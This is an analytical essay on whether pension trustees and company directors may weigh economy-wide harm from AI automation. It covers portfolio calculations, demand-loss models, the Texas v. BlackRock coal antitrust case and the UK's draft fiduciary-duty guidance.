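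The insurer's directors can therefore approve the AI system without considering what the claims handler's dismissal will cost supermarkets. They may still consider wider effects that matter to the insurer itself. Laster noted that a company whose conduct makes it a "pariah" will struggle to create lasting value for its own stockholders. It is less clear how much further directors may go. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts that boards have no duty to serve diversified investors but criticizes Laster's broad wording for casting doubt on whether they may do so.

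### Trustees who want what directors must refuse

*McRitchie* concerns directors' duties and does not forbid shareholders from using their own rights, including their votes, for the good of their whole portfolios. Laster described Gordon as arguing only that investors should use their rights this way, and that directors who go along with them would probably escape liability. Whether a pension trustee may vote this way depends on pension law.

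In *When Fiduciaries Collide* (2026), Paul Rissman, who co-founded the corporate governance and human rights group Rights CoLab, imagines how a fund's trustee and a company's directors could clash while both doing their duty. In his example, the trustee of a diversified retirement fund concludes that a company's low wages and carbon emissions threaten the economy and therefore the fund's returns. The fund's stake in the company is so small that any loss on it would be a "rounding error", so the trustee asks the board to change course. The board refuses because the change would reduce the company's long-term value, and the trustee then campaigns to vote the directors out.

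Rissman calls this a paradox, but fiduciaries who serve different people often want different things, and an election is an ordinary way to settle the disagreement. After the election, though, the new directors would owe the company the same duty as the old ones. They could slow the automation of claims only if they believed in good faith that this would be better for the insurer, not simply because it would benefit the pension fund's other shares.

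The campaign might not get that far. A board can refuse the resignation of a director who fails to win a majority. The largest asset managers have also become more cautious since February 2025, when SEC staff issued new guidance. It suggested that investors who press a company too hard may lose the right to disclose large stakes on a simpler form. Some managers now let clients opt in to a more active voting policy.

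Opponents are also trying to remove the legal basis for such votes. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has proposed a bill under which state pension funds could not treat a risk as material if it is mainly "systemic, general, or not investment-specific in nature". A trustee in a state that adopted it could still vote against an insurer's AI plan because the software makes expensive mistakes, but would struggle to justify the vote by citing a loss of demand across the economy. *Spence* offers little support for votes based on economy-wide harm, while the Labor Department's proposed rule seems more permissive.

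### What the portfolio gains when workers lose their wages

Suppose the trustees may consider the whole portfolio, and that their fund owns the same small fraction of every company. An insurer stops paying wages of W and pays c for an AI system instead. The AI supplier keeps a fraction μ of that payment as profit. The dismissed staff cut their spending by a fraction s of their lost wages, and other companies lose m in profit for each dollar of lost sales. Total profits across the portfolio change by

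(W − c) + μc − m·s·W

The table sets W at 100, μ at 0.3, s at 0.8 and m at 0.25. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The AI system costs 40 in one case and 85 in the other.

| | AI costs 40 | AI costs 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's saving | +60 | +15 |
| AI supplier's profit | +12 | +25.5 |
| Other companies' lost profit | −20 | −20 |
| Change in portfolio profits | +52 | +20.5 |
| Change if the fund does not own the AI supplier | +40 | −5 |
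| Wages the staff lose | −100 | −100 |

The staff lose 100 either way, but the fund bears only the 20 that their lost spending costs other companies. The fund therefore gains overall even when the AI system is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. A trustee who tried to protect returns by voting against the insurer's plan would have miscalculated.

In the expensive case, a fund that owns no part of the AI supplier loses 5 and has a financial reason to object, but a true universal owner collects the supplier's profit and has no such reason. The insurer would not normally pay more for the AI than it paid in wages, so c is at most W. The portfolio's worst result is therefore (μ − m·s)W, which with these numbers is still a gain of 10. A universal owner can lose only if m·s exceeds μ.

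The formula assumes that the insurer keeps what it saves, but competition might force it to cut premiums instead. If it passed on the whole 60 in the cheaper case, and its customers spent 80% of that elsewhere at the same profit margin, the portfolio's gain would shrink from 52 to 4. The universal owner would then benefit if insurers competed less, which is the dark side that Kahan and Rock describe.

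The value of s depends on who loses the wages. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) stresses that households with little wealth and little room to borrow cut spending most sharply when their income falls. It also cites Pew figures showing that workers in the jobs most exposed to AI earn $33 an hour, compared with $20 in the least exposed. Better-paid workers may be able to live on savings for a while, which would make s smaller. If the claims handler keeps up her spending by drawing down her savings, neither the supermarket nor the fund loses anything, but she gets poorer every month.

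The universal owner argument has a basic weakness as a way to protect workers. Most of the damage from automation falls on people, whereas much of the damage from pollution can fall on other companies. Harm to people affects the fund's returns only when they stop buying things.

### Models in which automation destroys demand

The calculation covers one insurer in an otherwise unchanged economy. If thousands of companies dismiss staff at once, demand may fall much further, because other companies that lose sales will also cut jobs, and those workers will spend less too. Suppose three-quarters of each lost sale would have gone to wages, and the workers who lose those wages cut their spending by 80% of the loss. The first 80 in lost sales eventually grows to 200, and other companies lose 50 in profit instead of 20. The portfolio's gain falls to 22 if the AI costs 40, and becomes a loss of 9.5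 if it costs 85. These figures are pessimistic because they leave out spending by the AI supplier's staff and by shareholders.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the competition that could lead there. Each company that automates a task keeps the whole saving, but the loss of workers' spending is spread across all its competitors. The companies would all do better if they all held back, yet each does better by automating, regardless of what the others do.

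This example applies their illustrative values to ten equal insurers. AI does a task for 30 that used to cost 100 in wages, saving 70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay and normally spend half their income in the sector, so each automated task reduces demand in the sector by 35. An insurer acting alone bears only a tenth of that loss, or 3.5. The example also assumes that the extra cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest.

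| Who coordinates | Share of tasks that the coordinating insurers automate |
|---|---|
| Each insurer decides alone | 66.5% |
| Five of the ten decide together | 52.5% |
| All ten decide together | 35% |

Joint profits rise by about 6% of original payroll when all ten firms limit automation together, but by only about 1% when each decides alone. An investor who owned all ten would therefore want roughly half as much automation as the firms would choose separately. This is the strongest support for the universal owner argument on labor, and it comes from a model that gives no weight to workers' welfare.

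Automation still raises joint profits at first, so this is not a case for stopping it. The investor would want none only if automating each task cost the sector more in lost demand than it saved in wages, which in this example happens once AI costs more than 65. As AI gets cheaper, the investor wants more automation, because the saving grows while the lost demand stays the same.

Profits also fall further in the model than in the earlier formula. Its companies keep producing the same amount but sell it for less, so every dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit, which makes m equal to 1. With m = 1, the earlier formula gives a loss of 8 instead of a gain of 52, and a loss of 39.5 instead of a gain of 20.5. Real companies that sell less also buy less and employ fewer people, so their profits fall by less than their sales, at least at first. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also treat the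 payment for AI purely as a cost, although a universal owner would get part of it back through its stake in the supplier.

Pension ownership does little to reduce excess automation in their model. If workers received all the insurers' profits and spent some of that money in the sector, each insurer would still automate 63.6% of its tasks. An agreement among only some of the insurers isn't enough either, and competition law limits shareholders' ability to organize one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct the excess. For these ten insurers, the tax would be 31.5 per task, equal to the part of the lost demand that falls on the other nine.

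One sign that companies were caught in the trap would be falling profits at those laying off large numbers of people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show, and the employment data are consistent with that.

### Who bears the loss in a slump

Even a slump caused by automation does not necessarily hurt shareholders. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and owners save much of their income. AI raises the owners' share of income, so total spending falls unless something else supports it. In the paper's numerical example, the owners' share rises from 40% to 43%, and AI raises the economy's potential output by 10%. The table shows the long-run results, calculated from those figures and rounded.

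| | Output | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed | 93 | 53 | 40 |
| Central bank keeps everyone employed | 110 | 63 | 47 |

In the slump, the owners' larger share exactly offsets the smaller economy, so workers bear the whole loss. A universal owner would have no financial reason to resist automation in either case. But it would have a strong reason to want the central bank to cut interest rates, since its income is 47 with full employment and 40 without. Fornaro and Wolf warn that cutting rates may cause inflation at first, and that rates may reach zero before the economy recovers. They also suggest subsidizing employment.

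In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas considers a far more extreme case, in which labor's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend only 20 because they already have most of what they want. Output falls from 100 to about 52, but the owners' income rises from 40 to about 50 because they now receive 95% of it. Workers' income drops from 60 to less than 3.

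Owners lose only when Imas accounts for investment. Companies that expect few customers stop building, the stock of machines shrinks, and output falls to about 37, of which owners receive about 35. That is less than the 40 they started with, so a universal owner would have reason to prefer the old economy. Imas thinks this outcome is unlikely because it would require the labor share to fall very far, wealthy people to run out of new things to want, and governments to do nothing while most of the population lost its income.

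Other models produce large job losses without a fall in demand. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, find that AI could triple productivity while reducing employment by 23%, with half of the loss in the first five years. If output per worker tripled and employment fell by that much, total output would still more than double. A diversified pension fund would probably do very well, whatever happened to the members who lost their jobs.

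These models reverse the sign of the portfolio calculation only under fairly narrow conditions, and widespread unemployment alone does not meet them. Lost sales must reduce profits heavily, and AI must save little compared with the demand it destroys, or investment must collapse along with wages.

### Taxes, unrest and financial crisis

A universal owner could also lose if governments tax profits to support people who have lost their jobs. In the original calculation, suppose taxes on the portfolio's companies fund benefits of b, and recipients spend 80% of them. The companies pay b and earn back 0.2b on the extra sales, so the portfolio loses 0.8b. Its gain disappears once benefits replace 65% of the lost wages if the AI costs 40, or about 26% if it costs 85.

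That gives the fund, but not the insurer, a reason to care how many people lose their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that a tax on profits leaves each company's decision unchanged, because the option that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it. A trustee could also oppose the tax, which would protect the portfolio more directly than opposing the layoffs.

Inequality may also slow growth or provoke unrest. Rissman cites World Bank economists who found that a one-point rise in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, lowers growth in income per person in the median country by more than one percentage point over five years. That evidence comes from economies without advanced AI, where educating and employing more people was a major source of growth. It may not apply where machines can do most of the work.

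Trustees would also have to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely gain. If AI were expected to raise a portfolio's value by 10%, it would have to add about 18 percentage points to the risk of a crisis that halved that value to cancel the gain on average. Trustees with pensions to pay might reasonably refuse even a smaller risk, but they would still need evidence that their votes reduced it.

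A financial crisis is the most plausible way for a diversified fund to lose money before wages collapse completely. The formula counts companies' profits but not debts, and a pension fund may own the claims handler's mortgage through a bond, or a loan to a business whose customers are office workers. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, notes that the top fifth of American earners account for roughly half to two-thirds of consumer spending, and that many of them have jobs exposed to AI. Lenders have assumed that these people's incomes are stable. The exposed markets include $13 trillion of US mortgages and $2.5 trillion of private credit worldwide.

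Chen presents the paper as a stress test, not a forecast. It describes an economy that either declines slowly and then stabilizes or enters a spiral in which each round of layoffs causes the next, depending on how quickly new kinds of work appear. The paper's threshold between these outcomes deserves little weight, because the formula in the proof implies that faster displacement makes the economy more stable, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. The list of exposed debts is more useful to trustees, who can check how much of their portfolio depends on white-collar salaries.

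If pension trustees find a serious risk, voting against one insurer's AI plan would do little, because its competitors would carry on with theirs. Public benefits or a tax on automation would cover the whole industry. Pension funds could lobby for either, but Rissman expects trustees to hesitate to spend members' money on a campaign that may fail.

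## Texas v. BlackRock: when shareholders jointly press companies to produce less

A typical pension fund owns only a tiny fraction of any large company, and slowing automation at one insurer would do little if its rivals kept automating. To slow automation across an industry, investors would have to act together and get competing companies to slow down together. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from coordinating in this way, and *Texas v. BlackRock*, a case about coal, is testing how far the law restricts their shareholders.

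### The states' case

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers. Two more states joined in January 2025. The states allege that the managers used their shares in nine competing coal companies to cut production and raise prices. Together the managers owned 25% to 34% of seven of these companies and about 11% and 8% of the other two.

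The states rely mainly on the managers' public conduct, as they have no recorded call or written deal between the three. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) describes that conduct. BlackRock and State Street joined Climate Action 100+ in 2020. In 2021 all three managers joined the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative, whose members aimed for net zero emissions across all their investments by 2050. BlackRock and Vanguard joined on the same day. BlackRock and State Street then voted against coal company directors over weak climate disclosure, and Vanguard held talks with at least four of the companies.

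The states' best evidence of an effect comes from the South Powder River Basin, a major coal region. Between 2019 and 2022, the price of its coal rose by 21.2%, the listed companies mined 18.2% less there, and privately owned companies mined 6.1% more. If the listed companies had sold all their coal at the market price, their revenue would have fallen by only about 1%, and they would have saved the cost of mining almost a fifth of their 2019 output. They may also have mined less for other reasons, such as doubt that high prices would last.

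The states rely on two federal statutes. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquiring or using shares where the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". It exempts investors who buy shares solely for investment and don't use them to reduce competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An investor acting alone could therefore violate Section 7 if it held large stakes in several competitors, but it could not violate Section 1.

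### What the judge decided in 2025

On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case go ahead. At that stage he had to assume the states' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the managers had done anything wrong.

The managers argued that Section 7 of the Clayton Act protects passive investors. Kernodle replied that investors lose this protection if they use votes or meetings to reduce competition, even if they don't control a company. In 1957, the Supreme Court had found that the chemical company du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors gave it enough influence to violate Section 7. Kernodle knew of no court that had decided whether an investor's stakes in competing companies could do so, but he saw nothing in the statute to rule it out.

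He called the alleged agreement "a close call". Similar conduct alone does not prove an agreement, so he looked for signs that the managers had not acted independently. He found that they shared a moral motive to fight climate change and an economic motive to profit from high coal prices. Either motive would have given them a reason to work together, because their combined stakes made success more likely.

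An agreement between coal companies to produce less would automatically be illegal. Kernodle declined to apply that rule to an agreement between the companies' shareholders because courts had no experience with such agreements, so the states will have to prove that this one harmed competition.

The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice had supported the states' reading of the law in their *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025). They said that investors may discuss board size, executive pay and public reporting with companies, but may not push competing companies toward business decisions that weaken competition. In their view, a climate motive does not excuse such conduct, just as it would not excuse airlines that fixed prices by cutting flights. The agencies also said that the country needs coal to power AI.

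In one of their examples, an investor may press a company to leave one market for a more profitable one, even though this reduces output in the first. But this could be illegal if the investor also owns a competitor that gains from the departure. That condition matters a great deal to diversified funds, because a universal owner always owns the competitor.

### The managers' defense and Vanguard's settlement

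The managers deny agreeing on anything. They point out that they joined and left the climate groups mostly at different times, voted differently on individual directors, and said publicly that they would keep making their own decisions. Vanguard never joined Climate Action 100+. BlackRock called the case "an absurd theory", according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025).

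They also dispute the effect. Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* reports that BlackRock blames the decline in coal production on years of falling demand from power plants. Output rises if the comparison starts in 2020 instead of 2019, but Kernodle accepted 2019 for now because the pandemic had cut demand in 2020. The federal agencies add that an agreement can be harmful even when output grows, if output would have grown faster without it. That is correct, but it means the case depends on an estimate of how much coal the companies would have mined without any pressure.

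Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Under the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), it accepted these limits, among others, on its own US funds for five years:

- It may vote and talk to companies only to seek the best long-term returns for investors in each fund.
- It may not try to direct a company's strategy or operations, nominate directors, file shareholder proposals or threaten to sell shares.
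- It must leave PRI and stay out of groups that advocate specific output or emissions targets.
- It must tell each company at the start of a meeting that it does not intend to influence strategy.

Vanguard may still raise governance issues and the disclosure of material risks if it thinks this will increase long-term value "at the particular company in question". That wording largely excludes the universal owner argument.

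Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) notes that SEC rules already restrict much of this conduct. *Fiduciary Stewardship, Systemic Risk, and Democratic Authority* (2026), a critique published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, stresses that the settlement limits Vanguard's ability to support environmental and social proposals. The agreement lets Vanguard vote for a proposal requesting a report on AI and jobs but forbids it to file one.

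BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. In March 2026 they asked Kernodle to dismiss claims based on higher electricity bills, arguing that too many other businesses come between coal producers and electricity consumers. The states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for these indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* lists no trial or final ruling.

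### Does common ownership reduce competition by itself?

Economists have argued for years about whether investors who own shares in competing companies weaken competition even when they don't ask the companies for anything. An airline whose main shareholders also own shares in its rivals might have less reason to start a fare war.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that common ownership of airlines raised fares on the average US route by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reexamined the evidence in 2022 and found no such effect. The original measure combined airlines' market shares with data on who owned the airlines, and Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone attributed its link with fares to the market shares. This is a strong objection because fares and market shares influence each other regardless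 of who the owners are.

The federal agencies have been cautious too. In 2017 they warned against broad limits on common ownership without "compelling evidence" of harm, partly because such limits would make it harder for savers to diversify. They repeated that view in the coal case. SIFMA's *State of Texas, et al. v. BlackRock, et. al* (2025), a brief from the securities industry, asks whether passive investors could break the law simply by owning shares in competing companies. Kernodle answered that the states were challenging how the managers had used their shares, not that they owned them.

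This ruling therefore poses little legal risk to an ordinary index fund for holding shares in ten insurers, but the risk rises once the fund's manager asks those insurers to change what they do.

### State laws against ESG investing

Some states have also used their own money to discourage ESG policies. A 2021 Texas law, Senate Bill 13, requires the state to list financial companies that "boycott energy companies". Public bodies generally may not invest in or do business with a listed company. A federal judge struck the law down in February 2026 on free speech and due process grounds, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold in May. Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026) explains that the appeals judges saw the law as a rule about investment and state spending rather than speech.

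Oklahoma's version required state pension funds to stop using managers on a similar list. Those managers controlled more than 60% of the public employees' fund. In April 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that applying the law to that fund was unconstitutional, because the state constitution requires the fund to serve its members alone. Fiduciary duty thus protected the members from politicians who wanted to help the oil industry. In a state with a similar constitution, it might also defeat a law ordering pension funds to avoid AI companies in order to save jobs.

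Other states have passed laws targeting the firms that advise shareholders on voting. Laws in Indiana and Kansas require extra disclosure when an adviser recommends voting against management. Federal courts have blocked enforcement of both laws, and of a related Texas law, against the firms that challenged them.

The threat of losing state business may matter more than the court rulings. Texas kept BlackRock on its list until the summer of 2025. Bernd (2026), in *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*, reports that the company has since regained favor with the state's leaders as it invests heavily in data centers and the gas plants that power them. A manager seeking public pension business in Texas now has good commercial reasons to help build AI and few to slow it down.

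### Why fiduciary and antitrust law pull in opposite directions

In *Spence*, one Texas federal judge found that BlackRock's climate stewardship had served ends other than members' returns. In the coal case, another judge, Kernodle, let states argue that this stewardship had raised BlackRock's returns illegally. The rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because *Spence* focused on an oil company and Kernodle has made no findings of fact. But together they leave diversified investors with few legally safe reasons to act jointly.

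The table shows how each body of law would probably treat investors who pressed competing insurers to automate more slowly.

| Investors' reason | Fiduciary law, as read in *Spence* | Antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers will lose their jobs | Disloyal | No defense if competition suffers |
| All the insurers will earn more if they all hold back | Possibly loyal | Evidence of a motive to restrict competition |
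| One insurer's software is making expensive mistakes | Loyal | Little risk if the investor raises it with that insurer alone |

The middle row, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument, is the most awkward for trustees. Having their analysis in her files would help a trustee accused of disloyalty, but it would also help the states' lawyers in an antitrust case.

Investors might reply that their plan differs from a cartel. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, companies that hold back from replacing workers can charge more because people who keep their jobs have more to spend, not because the companies are exploiting their customers. This argument is stronger than any the coal managers could make for expensive coal, but a court might well treat it as a social justification, which Kernodle said cannot excuse a restraint of trade. Hanawalt and Fitch (2026) note that US antitrust officials have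 not endorsed cooperation between competitors even for sustainability.

### Asking for disclosure about AI and jobs

A request for information is usually the safest joint request investors can make. The federal agencies treat talks about public reporting as ordinary, and Vanguard's settlement allows talks about legally required disclosure of material risks. But Kernodle also let the states pursue a separate claim about disclosure. Forecasts of the lifetime emissions from a company's coal would let its competitors work out how much coal it planned to mine, and knowing each other's plans could help them all produce less.

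The same could happen with AI. If competing AI companies published how much computing power they planned to offer customers each year, they could more easily avoid building so much that prices fell. Investors would be safer asking how many jobs AI replaced last year and how the board supervises its use. SOC Investment Group asked four technology companies, some of which compete in cloud computing, mainly about revenue and returns, so the risk looks small. But investors should be careful about adding questions on future prices or capacity.

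### Asking for safety or retraining commitments

Retraining creates little antitrust risk if each insurer decides how much to spend and keeps competing for customers. It may be harder to justify under fiduciary law, because a manager would need evidence that retraining improves returns. BlackRock avoided both problems in Texas by making a gift. In May 2026 it announced $30 million to train 12,000 people in the electrical trades, or about $2,500 each. The training is meant to help meet the shortage of workers for data centers, and it doesn't help claims handlers who can't become electricians.

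The antitrust risk of safety commitments varies more. In an earlier case, an appeals court allowed a trade association to certify products that met its quality standard, because manufacturers could still sell uncertified products. Investors could similarly publish a safety standard for AI and let each company decide whether to follow it. They would run a greater risk if they agreed to vote against directors of any company that released a model before a common date, because they would be helping competitors delay their products together, even if their motive was safety.

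### Asking for slower deployment

A joint campaign for slower deployment carries the most antitrust risk of the three, because delay can harm customers. Suppose AI would cut the cost of handling claims by $40 per policy a year, and competition would pass $30 of this on to customers. If investors persuaded insurers with a combined 10 million policies to wait a year, customers would pay $300 million more. The wages that claims handlers earned during that year would not count in the investors' defense.

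The investors could conspire without meeting. In a 1939 case that the agencies cite, a cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form an illegal conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to join a plan. Pension funds that signed a public pledge to make insurers automate more slowly might be accepting such an invitation.

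Judges have reached different results in recent antitrust cases against oil companies. Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims* reports that a federal judge let buyers pursue claims that producers had conspired to slow drilling. Another judge dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had conspired for decades to delay renewable energy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit*. The dismissal may help investors accused of delaying a technology, though it doesn't establish that investors may legally do so.

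Small funds would face less antitrust risk because they have little influence. A coalition large enough to slow a whole industry could attract a serious antitrust claim.

Such a coalition could still lobby for a tax on automation, because US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even by competitors who want rules that would raise prices.

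## The UK draft guidance on members' future standard of living

On November 5, 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) opened a consultation on draft guidance about trustees' investment duties. The draft encourages trustees to consider risks to the whole economy, new technology, and what members' pensions will buy as well as how large they will be. Less than three weeks later, the US Labor Department moved in the opposite direction. The UK draft is the most developed official attempt so far to interpret members' interests more broadly than Megarry did in *Cowan*, and an English trustee worried about AI would probably start with it.

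### How a proposed law became guidance

In March 2025 the law firm Eversheds Sutherland and the pension provider NatWest Cushon published a legal opinion that trustees may reasonably consider members' future standard of living in retirement. According to Professional Pensions' *Legal interpretation argues trustees can take broader view of fiduciary duty*, the two firms thought this gave trustees more freedom to invest in private markets. AI companies get much of their new money from these markets, so a broader reading of members' interests could send more pension savings into AI.

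Campaigners wanted Parliament to settle the question. ShareAction, which promotes responsible investment, worked with the Labour MP Liam Byrne on an amendment to the Pension Schemes Bill, which he put forward in October 2025. The amendment would have let trustees consider "system-level" risks, the foreseeable effects of their investments on standards of living, and members' views. Thirty-four MPs from several parties signed it, which ShareAction says made it the second most popular amendment to the bill.

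Torsten Bell, the pensions minister, rejected the amendment in December 2025 but promised guidance on the same factors. Mallowstreet's *Statutory guidance set to clarify fiduciary duty* reports that he agreed trustees needed more clarity, but wanted to consult first and be able to revise the guidance later. Trustees would be free to consider these factors "if they so wish". Pensions for Purpose's *The voice of pensions* (2026) reports that many experts at a government roundtable in early 2026 doubted that guidance would be enough without a change in the law.

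DWP set up a working group under Sir Robin Knowles, a High Court judge who had led the Financial Markets Law Committee's 2024 paper on sustainability and climate change, *Pension Fund Trustees and Fiduciary Duties*. The group first met in March 2026. Its members, listed by IPE, included ShareAction and the law firms Eversheds Sutherland and Sackers, all of which had already worked on proposals for a broader reading. NEST and USS, two large pension schemes that would have to apply the guidance, also had seats.

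### What the draft allows

According to Conway's *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation*, the draft explains that financially material factors, those that could affect returns, can arise in a single investment, across a portfolio or throughout the economy, and that their effects may be indirect. The draft's examples include climate change, biodiversity loss, technological developments and the resilience of the economy.

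Trustees may take a risk seriously even if nobody can reliably quantify it. For example, no one knows how likely AI layoffs are to cause a wave of mortgage defaults, but trustees could still limit the scheme's exposure to mortgages if they recorded the evidence, took advice and explained their reasoning.

The draft would also let trustees consider how an investment decision affects members' cost of living in later years and the purchasing power of their pensions, provided there is a credible financial connection. Trustees have always tried to earn more than inflation, but the draft would also let them consider whether the scheme's own investments raise or lower prices. For instance, a scheme that finances new housing might help hold down the rents its members will pay in old age.

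Bell told the House of Commons that the guidance "does not create new legal duties, protections or liabilities" and that "investment decisions remain for trustees to make" (UK Parliament's *Pension Funds* (2026)). Environmental, social and governance factors are relevant where trustees consider them financially material. The draft therefore keeps the priority that *Cowan* gave to financial interests but expands the list of factors that can affect them.

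Some of the risks on that list are already familiar. In 2025, the Pensions Regulator described managing systemic risk as a "core part" of effective trusteeship, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pensions Regulator publishes blog on trusteeship and managing systemic risk* (2025). The draft guidance's passage on living costs is more of a departure.

### Bolder proposals

Two Sackers lawyers had worked with ShareAction and the Impact Investing Institute, a nonprofit, on a stronger version in 2025. The Impact Investing Institute's *Proposed draft changes to the Occupational Pension Schemes (Investment) Regulations 2005* would partly define members' "best interests", a term the 2005 regulations use without defining it. The changes would let trustees consider how the companies they invest in affect members' standards of living, health, and "social and economic well-being".

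Trustees would only need to follow a proper decision-making process. They would not have to show that effects on living standards were financially material, or pass the Law Commission's two-part test for non-financial factors. If they found such an effect financially material, they would have a duty to consider and manage it. "Manage" here means taking some effective step or making a careful decision, since no scheme could be expected to remove the risk altogether.

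The DWP draft and the Institute's version differ in wording that would matter for AI. As Conway describes it, the DWP draft concerns the effects of trustees' investment decisions, while the Institute's version, like Byrne's amendment, concerns the effects of the companies themselves. An insurer that replaces its claims department with AI plainly affects the claims handlers, but a trustee's decision to hold the insurer's shares hardly affects them. Under the Institute's wording, a trustee could count the harm without first proving that her own decision changed it. That would give trustees more freedom, but it could also lead them to sell shares in the name of members' well-being without helping any member.

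*A Legal Framework for Impact*, a 2021 report by the law firm Freshfields on eleven jurisdictions, including the UK, distinguishes investors who pursue a social or environmental goal because it will help their returns from those who pursue it for its own sake. A trustee who presses insurers to retrain their staff is in the first group if she does it because mass unemployment would damage the whole portfolio, and in the second if she does it because the staff deserve better. Freshfields found that the law generally lets investors act in the first way, and may require them to consider doing so, but gives them much less room to act in the second.

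The DWP draft stays within the first kind of investing. The Institute's version comes close to the second, because trustees could act on members' well-being without proving any effect on returns. The investor network PRI, which had helped commission the Freshfields report, had already urged DWP to issue guidance in its response to a government call for evidence on trustees' skills (PRI, 2023).

### Lower returns, vagueness and political pressure

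Peter Bedford, a Conservative MP, questioned Bell about the draft in November 2026. He asked what assessment the government had made of the effect on pension pots if trustees chose lower-yielding investments to deal with systemic risk. In his reply, published in UK Parliament's *Workplace Pensions* (2026), Bell described the experts who had worked on the draft and repeated that trustees would decide for themselves, but he mentioned no assessment and gave no figures. He gave the same answer, word for word, to two of Bedford's other questions.

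Bedford's concern is reasonable, because small differences in return add up. Take a 25-year-old customer service worker who earns £26,000 and has 8% of her pay, or £2,080 a year, going into her pension. If the fund earns 3% a year above inflation, she will have about £157,000 in today's money after 40 years. At 2.8% she will have about £150,000.

Supporters reply that ignoring large risks is expensive too. Professional Pensions' *Climate warming scenarios could hit pension fund returns by up to 30%* (2026) reports an Ortec Finance estimate that global warming of 2°C to 3°C by 2100 would cut long-term pension fund returns by 10% to 30%. This is a good reason to avoid investments that a hotter climate would damage, but a weaker reason to accept lower returns in the hope of preventing the warming, which no single scheme can do. The argument is weaker still for AI, because widespread automation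 would probably raise a diversified fund's returns.

The UK Shareholders' Association (UKSA) wants trustees to put members' financial outcomes ahead of other considerations, but accepts that they may consider a wide range of factors, including long-term risks (UKSA, 2026). Its position is closer to the draft guidance than it first sounds, because the two differ mainly on what counts as "financial".

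Vagueness is a more serious problem. Bedford asked whether the guidance would protect trustees who refused to consider factors that nobody could quantify. Bell said the guidance created no new protections. Bedford then asked whether such trustees would be in breach of duty, and whether Bell would publish any legal advice on the point. Bell did not say whether he would publish any. Supporters of the guidance also have reason to be disappointed. Sustainable Investor's *Bell tolls for UK's fiduciary duty debate* reports that James Alexander, head of the sustainable investment association UKSIF, had called statutory guidance important because it would give trustees legal protection.

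The guidance could still help in practice, because following it would be good evidence of a careful process. But a judge would be free to decide that a particular effect on living costs was too remote to consider.

ShareAction would prefer legislation to guidance, partly because trustees need not follow guidance and a future government could misuse it. Ministers told the House of Lords that changing the law might create "rigid and complex obligations", but ShareAction rejects this claim.

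The present government wants pension schemes to invest more in the British economy, and its Pension Schemes Bill included a temporary power to require some investments. ShareAction's chief executive, Catherine Howarth, promoted the amendment partly by arguing that it would allow "significant investment in the domestic economy". But in 2025, according to mallowstreet, lawyers advising the board that oversees local government pensions suggested that investing for economic growth should count as non-financial.

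A minister who wanted pension schemes to finance data centers could argue that this would raise living standards, because growth may raise incomes and automation may make services cheaper. Supporters answer that trustees would keep the final decision, which is true of guidance but much less so of a power to mandate investments.

### Would a lost job count?

The draft seems to use "standard of living" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, where losing a job lowers it. Conway's account mentions living costs and the real value of retirement income but not wages, and the Eversheds opinion was about living standards in retirement. On that reading, trustees could consider whether the customer service worker will be able to afford food at 75, but not whether she can at 45.

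The guidance could be read more widely. LexisNexis' *DWP sets out scope of forthcoming fiduciary duty guidance for pension trustees* reports that the department planned to cover how investments affect members' long-term outcomes, "such as their standard of living", and a career cut short is a long-term outcome. But the department stressed that the guidance would operate within existing legal obligations, which concern the money held to pay pensions.

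Even the Impact Investing Institute's version might not cover wages. Under it, trustees would look at the rest of members' lifetimes while the scheme's benefits "will be payable", and its explanatory paper limits this to the expected duration of benefit payments. A court could read that as retirement only. A trustee would then have to argue that people who spend decades without work reach retirement poorer and in worse health, which is often true.

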